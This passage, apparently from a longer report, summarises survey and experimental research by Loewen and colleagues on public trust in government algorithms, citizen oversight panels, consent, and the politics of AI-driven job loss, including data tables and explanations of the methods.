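Loewen's data come from 2018 to 2020, before chatbots were in general use. Many respondents had to imagine an algorithm from a few sentences, whereas people today can draw on their own experiences with AI, which may have made them more or less trusting. The Hungarian and British experiments suggest that people are still uneasy about losing human involvement and control, but neither repeated Loewen's questions. His figures for future trust in an algorithm are best treated as a baseline from before chatbots.

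### Panels, responsible officials and a catalogue

Loewen's standing citizen panel would work like a university's research ethics board, the committee that must approve studies on people. Its members would be ordinary citizens with no stake in the outcome, who would learn enough about data and AI to judge proposals. A department that wanted to use AI beyond some agreed boundary would have to explain its reasons and get the panel's permission. Loewen thought this could be faster and more flexible than changing the law each time.

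A panel could deal with distinctions that a general survey misses. Loewen said that nobody would really object if the office issuing health cards took their address from the driving-licence database, but that people might object if government linked their health information. Panel members would also have time to compare a proposal with the present system, which could help separate habit from considered judgement.

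But as the members learn more, they become less like the rest of the public. Their approval would be good evidence of what citizens would accept on reflection, but other people would still be reacting to a headline. Permanent citizen bodies exist, and a collection from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR includes a chapter on the one in Paris. Researchers would still need to test whether approval by such a body makes other people trust an algorithm. They could give respondents a story like the surgeon's and tell half of them that a citizen panel had approved the system.

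The second safeguard is the documented chain of decisions that ministries already have, with a responsible official at the end. In his closing lecture, Loewen said that this official must be able to defend the result without having seen all the deliberation behind it. That is hard to do if one link in the chain is a model that nobody can explain. Wong added that having a person in the loop does not automatically make a decision transparent, because people often cannot say exactly why they decided something.

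Officials also need to be free to disagree with an algorithm. Ethicists have worried that fear of punishment will lead officials to follow its advice too readily. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) examined how people blame judges who follow or reject an algorithm's advice, and found no support for the effects they had expected. This is mildly reassuring, although officials may worry more about a superior's reaction than the public's.

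None of this helps with systems that nobody knows about. Loewen said that there was surely an official somewhere who had written an algorithm to get through applications faster and leave early for the weekend. Sidhu and colleagues cite an assessment that found 45 percent of US federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies had already experimented with AI and machine learning. Loewen wanted regular audits to understand and catalogue what departments use, without treating every system they find as a violation. This seems the easiest of his proposals to adopt and the one that the others depend on, since a panel cannot review an algorithm it doesn't know about. Lenient audits might reveal more systems, but somebody would still have to stop the harmful ones.

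Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets rules for the public service, has a directive on automated decisions and a tool for assessing an algorithm's impact. Loewen said he was a big fan of both but warned against false certainty, since such a tool misses bias along traits nobody has measured. Open appeals might reveal some of this bias, but people who don't know they have anything in common are unlikely to complain together.

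### Wong's standard for consent

Wong asked for explicit and informed consent because the implicit consent people give by living under a country's laws seemed too weak a basis for algorithmic government. Informed consent includes knowing the drawbacks. Wong wanted data literacy to become a right, like learning to read and count, and wanted government to check each use of AI for harm to human rights such as equality before the law and access to welfare.

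For some services, government could ask each person for consent. EU law already allows certain fully automated decisions when the individual consents. But this would not work for tax audits, because people who hide income would decline. Consent to audits has to be collective, so a citizen panel would be most useful there. The panel would also have to take particular account of the people most exposed to errors, since Wong did not think a majority was enough.

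Wong's standard would probably reduce public support for government use of AI, at least at first. It requires officials to explain the risks, and in the British experiment, adding a single risk to a list of benefits made most people want less AI. On Wong's view, officials should respond to that loss of support by fixing the system or dropping it, though a minister who wants to automate might prefer to keep quiet about the risks. Discussing facial recognition, Wong said that government should sometimes stop and improve a technology before using it more widely, and that citizens' groups were right to resist its misuse by the police. A panel could meet this standard only if it had the power to refuse, as a research ethics board does.

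## Fear of job loss and the party politics of AI

Citizens may also oppose AI in government because they fear it will eliminate jobs. In his 2021 lecture, Loewen said that in every country his team had studied, the more people feared job loss, the less they supported algorithmic government. This is only a correlation, so although fear of unemployment may make people dislike algorithms in general, an existing distrust of new technology could easily explain both attitudes.

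The team's larger concern is that parties will use fear of AI to win votes, as some did with fear of trade and immigration. That would require frightened people to change how they vote or what they demand from politicians. The team has found plenty of fear but less evidence of either change.

### Fear without a party

For the 2019 Public Policy Forum report, the researchers surveyed 1,995 Canadians that May and June and compared their beliefs about automation with their actual exposure to it. Respondents regularly underestimated their exposure, and most did not expect to lose their jobs to automation soon.

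Fear of job loss was associated with populism and nativism. According to the Public Policy Forum's *Report Preview* (2019), people who expected greater job losses were more likely to mistrust elites and parties, to want a strong leader and to favour restrictions on immigration. This fear explained more of the differences in populist attitudes than age, income or any other personal characteristic in the survey.

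The preview also states that fear of job loss was greater than exposure to it. This can be reconciled with the finding that people underestimate their exposure if they worry about jobs in the country as a whole but think their own is safe. In that case, their fear probably depends more on what they hear about the economy than on what happens at their workplace. Populist beliefs could also cause fear of job loss rather than result from it, since people who think elites serve only themselves have reason to expect employers to use machines against workers.

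Neither fear nor exposure was clearly related to how people intended to vote in the coming federal election. Worried voters did not think any one party was better at managing technological change. The most popular policies were incentives for companies to retrain workers, more spending on science and technology education, and retraining for older workers. Cutting immigration was less popular.

The results on voting may be specific to Canada, which had no large populist-right party in 2019. The team later studied 15 European democracies and found that people who saw a greater risk of losing their work to automation were more likely to vote for either the left or the populist right, depending on how they understood the threat.

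### Fairness, prices and policy

In March 2022, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues tested whether information about automation changes opinions. They told 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a manufacturer introducing new technology, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair (*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, 2024).

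| What respondents read | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| A news-style story about lost jobs and lower wages | 3.23 |
| A short text saying that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall | 3.68 |
| Four tables with figures for jobs, wages and prices | 3.37 |

People thought the decision fairer when they read about its benefits as well as its costs, especially when the benefits were described vaguely rather than with exact figures. The team suggests that people who saw no figures imagined a better outcome than the tables described. On average, the tables showed the company losing 100 of its 200 low-skilled workers and gaining 67 high-skilled ones, while prices fell by about 21 percent.

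However, some of the gap between readers of the news-style story and readers of the short text may come from sympathy rather than the information, because the story quoted an employee with 20 years' service who called the change "devastating". The experiment also had no group that read nothing about costs or benefits, so it cannot show whether the story lowered people's opinion of automation or the other texts raised it.

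The tables formed a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe something by several features and choose the value of each at random. One table might combine a 50 percent price cut with 150 lost jobs, and the next no price cut with 50 lost jobs. Over thousands of tables, those with a large price cut have the same average mix of job and wage changes as those without one, so any difference in their ratings must come from the price.

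Price had the largest effect on fairness ratings, which averaged 3.52 when prices halved and 3.19 when they stayed the same. People also cared about job numbers and pay cuts for low-skilled workers, but not about pay rises for high-skilled workers. The best combination of prices and jobs averaged 3.60, and even the worst averaged 3.09, slightly above the middle of the scale.

The importance of a feature in a conjoint experiment depends on the range of values the researchers choose. Halving the price of a car is an enormous benefit that few companies could offer. A 5 percent cut might have mattered much less than the loss of 150 jobs.

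None of this information changed what people wanted from government. Support for all eight policies in the survey was about the same in the three groups, although Magistro and colleagues had predicted that people who read only about downsides would lean towards policies that protect jobs, such as limits on trade. Retraining was the most popular policy everywhere, and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration were the least popular. A politician could apparently persuade voters that a company is behaving unfairly without making them want a different policy. The team suggests that repeated messages might do more than a single text, but did not test this.

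### AI compared with offshoring

Offshoring, the movement of work abroad, is a useful comparison for generative AI because it has already caused a political backlash. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, a 2025 article by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues in the American Journal of Political Science, compares the two using a conjoint experiment. In November 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians to judge scenarios with different changes in jobs and prices.

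People responded to prices at least as strongly as to jobs in every scenario, which supports the earlier result. They also preferred AI to offshoring. Democrats had an especially strong preference, while the views of Republicans and Canadians varied more. In a related essay, *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) explained that Democrats were generally optimistic even when AI displaced workers, but Republicans became more sceptical when it threatened jobs.

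The general preference may be partly because offshoring gives the lost jobs to foreigners. When jobs are lost to AI, there is no foreign worker to resent, so a nationalist party may find it harder to use as a political issue. The partisan gap could change with the party in power, since the survey took place under a Democratic president.

### Four sets of beliefs about AI

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the team's fullest study of a possible backlash, uses the same survey. Borwein, Magistro, Loewen and two colleagues published it in Public Opinion Quarterly in 2026, after an earlier version called *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They argue that parties' ability to exploit AI depends on people's causal beliefs, meaning what they think AI will do to prices, jobs, wages and firms, and so who they think will win and lose.

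The team asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians about these effects and looked for common patterns in their answers with latent class analysis. The method assumes the population contains a few hidden groups whose members tend to answer alike. A computer estimates each group's size and how likely its members are to give each answer, choosing the values that best fit the data.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, 80 percent of people think AI will replace workers and 80 percent think it will lower wages. In the second, both figures are 20 percent. The method treats the two answers as independent within each group, so 64 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second would agree with both statements. A respondent who agrees with both therefore has a 94 percent chance of belonging to the first group. A respondent who agrees with only one is equally likely to belong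 to either group.

The team found four groups, which Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes as follows:

- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think AI will replace workers.
- Skeptics doubt that AI will have its promised effects.
- Uncertains do not know what AI will do.

According to the team's 2024 essay, Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers. Substituters also expected lower wages and more inequality, with companies benefiting while workers fell behind. The Skeptics are harder to define. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as people without decisive views, and a political campaign may win over undecided people more easily than people who think the whole subject is exaggerated.

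People who saw AI as a threat tended to prefer policies that delay job loss to policies that help workers adapt. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers favoured retraining and wage insurance, which typically covers part of the lost pay when someone who loses a job has to take a worse-paid one. These are relative differences between the two groups, and retraining is still the most popular policy overall.

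In the United States, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. The team concludes from this that politicians could easily exploit the divisions over AI. The pattern gives that conclusion some support, but the policies Substituters support do not all suit one party. Limits on immigration fit a Republican campaign much better than new taxes and heavy regulation of business do.

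Populists could also take the opposite position on AI. The team's 2024 essay describes a proposal by the Parti Québécois, a Quebec nationalist party, to use automation and robots in place of immigrant workers. The team warns that Republicans might adopt the same idea. It would appeal to Substituters who want less immigration but also make them fear for their jobs, and the survey cannot show which reaction would be stronger.

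It is also unclear whether people choose a party because of their beliefs about AI or take those beliefs from their party. If they follow their party, the divisions could change quickly when its leaders change their minds. Magistro plans four more surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, which should show whether the groups are stable.

### Women, politicians and other countries

Attitudes to AI also differ by gender. About 3,000 people in the November 2023 survey rated whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, on a scale from 1 to 10. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. The team, including Loewen, also used questions about lotteries to measure how willing people were to take risks. Women's greater caution and exposure to AI helped explain the gap, according to Caltech.

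Job exposure to AI cannot fully explain the gender gap. Borwein told Fortune (2026) that women saw AI as riskier than men did both in jobs that AI was likely to complement and in jobs it threatened. Northeastern University (2026) reported that women were more sceptical only when AI's economic effects were uncertain. A guarantee for displaced workers might therefore reduce the gap more than general enthusiasm about AI would. American women vote Democratic more often than men do, although Democrats are more optimistic about AI than Republicans are. A party that campaigned strongly for or against AI could divide its own supporters.

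North American opinion may also be a poor guide to the rest of the world. In Loewen's 21-country survey, people in rich democracies were less optimistic about AI than people elsewhere. According to the Cornell Chronicle, Loewen has since said that optimism is lowest in the United States. People in poorer countries may be more optimistic because they expect more growth from AI, but online surveys there may also miss many of the people with the least education and the most to lose.

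Politicians and citizens also differ. For *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, Magistro and Borwein surveyed 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often thought that technology complements workers, and favoured long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to expect it to replace workers and to want protection from immediate harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the two groups' make-up.

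This gap leaves room for a politician who takes citizens' side. But the study is by two of Loewen's regular co-authors and uses the same method as the North American survey, so it is not independent support for the team's forecast. They also found that politicians were more sceptical of technology's benefits in communities highly exposed to earlier automation. Local politicians may therefore move towards their voters as AI's effects become visible, which would leave a smaller gap for an outsider to exploit.

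### Evidence on a backlash

The most direct outside test comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and November 2024. Some respondents read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. Among those who did not, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject.

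The table shows how each statement changed these last two figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No detectable change |

The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a party leading a backlash would use, made people more likely to want intervention and to mention job losses, but it neither reduced nor increased their willingness to act. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces this willingness is therefore too broad. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed a petition online, and just over half of the signers chose the balanced one.

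The effects did not differ significantly by ideology or country. In a smaller follow-up survey about two months later, the team found no lasting effect on policy preferences. These results count against the idea that AI is easy to turn into a partisan issue. But the statements came from an invented politician, so the experiment could not show what happens when a leader people already support takes a side. The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, which may have made a petition seem less necessary.

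An earlier experiment by Loewen's team, which Battiston and colleagues cite, gives another reason for doubt. Candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Fear of job loss may also be hard to increase. In March 2024, American researchers told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. One of the researchers, Anil Menon, concluded that beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn", according to UC Merced.

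Election results do not clearly show a backlash either. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, studied the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 and found that AI adoption increased the Democratic share of the vote. They attribute this partly to better local economic conditions. Voters may have been rewarding a party for growth without thinking about AI, and the result could reverse if AI begins to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

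Opposition has been more visible where AI needs land and electricity. Political Wire reported that in November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. According to Capital B, opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These complaints do not depend on a forecast about jobs, and residents can blame a particular building for them. The complaint about bills also fits the team's finding that people respond strongly to prices, since a higher electricity bill is a monthly cost of AI.
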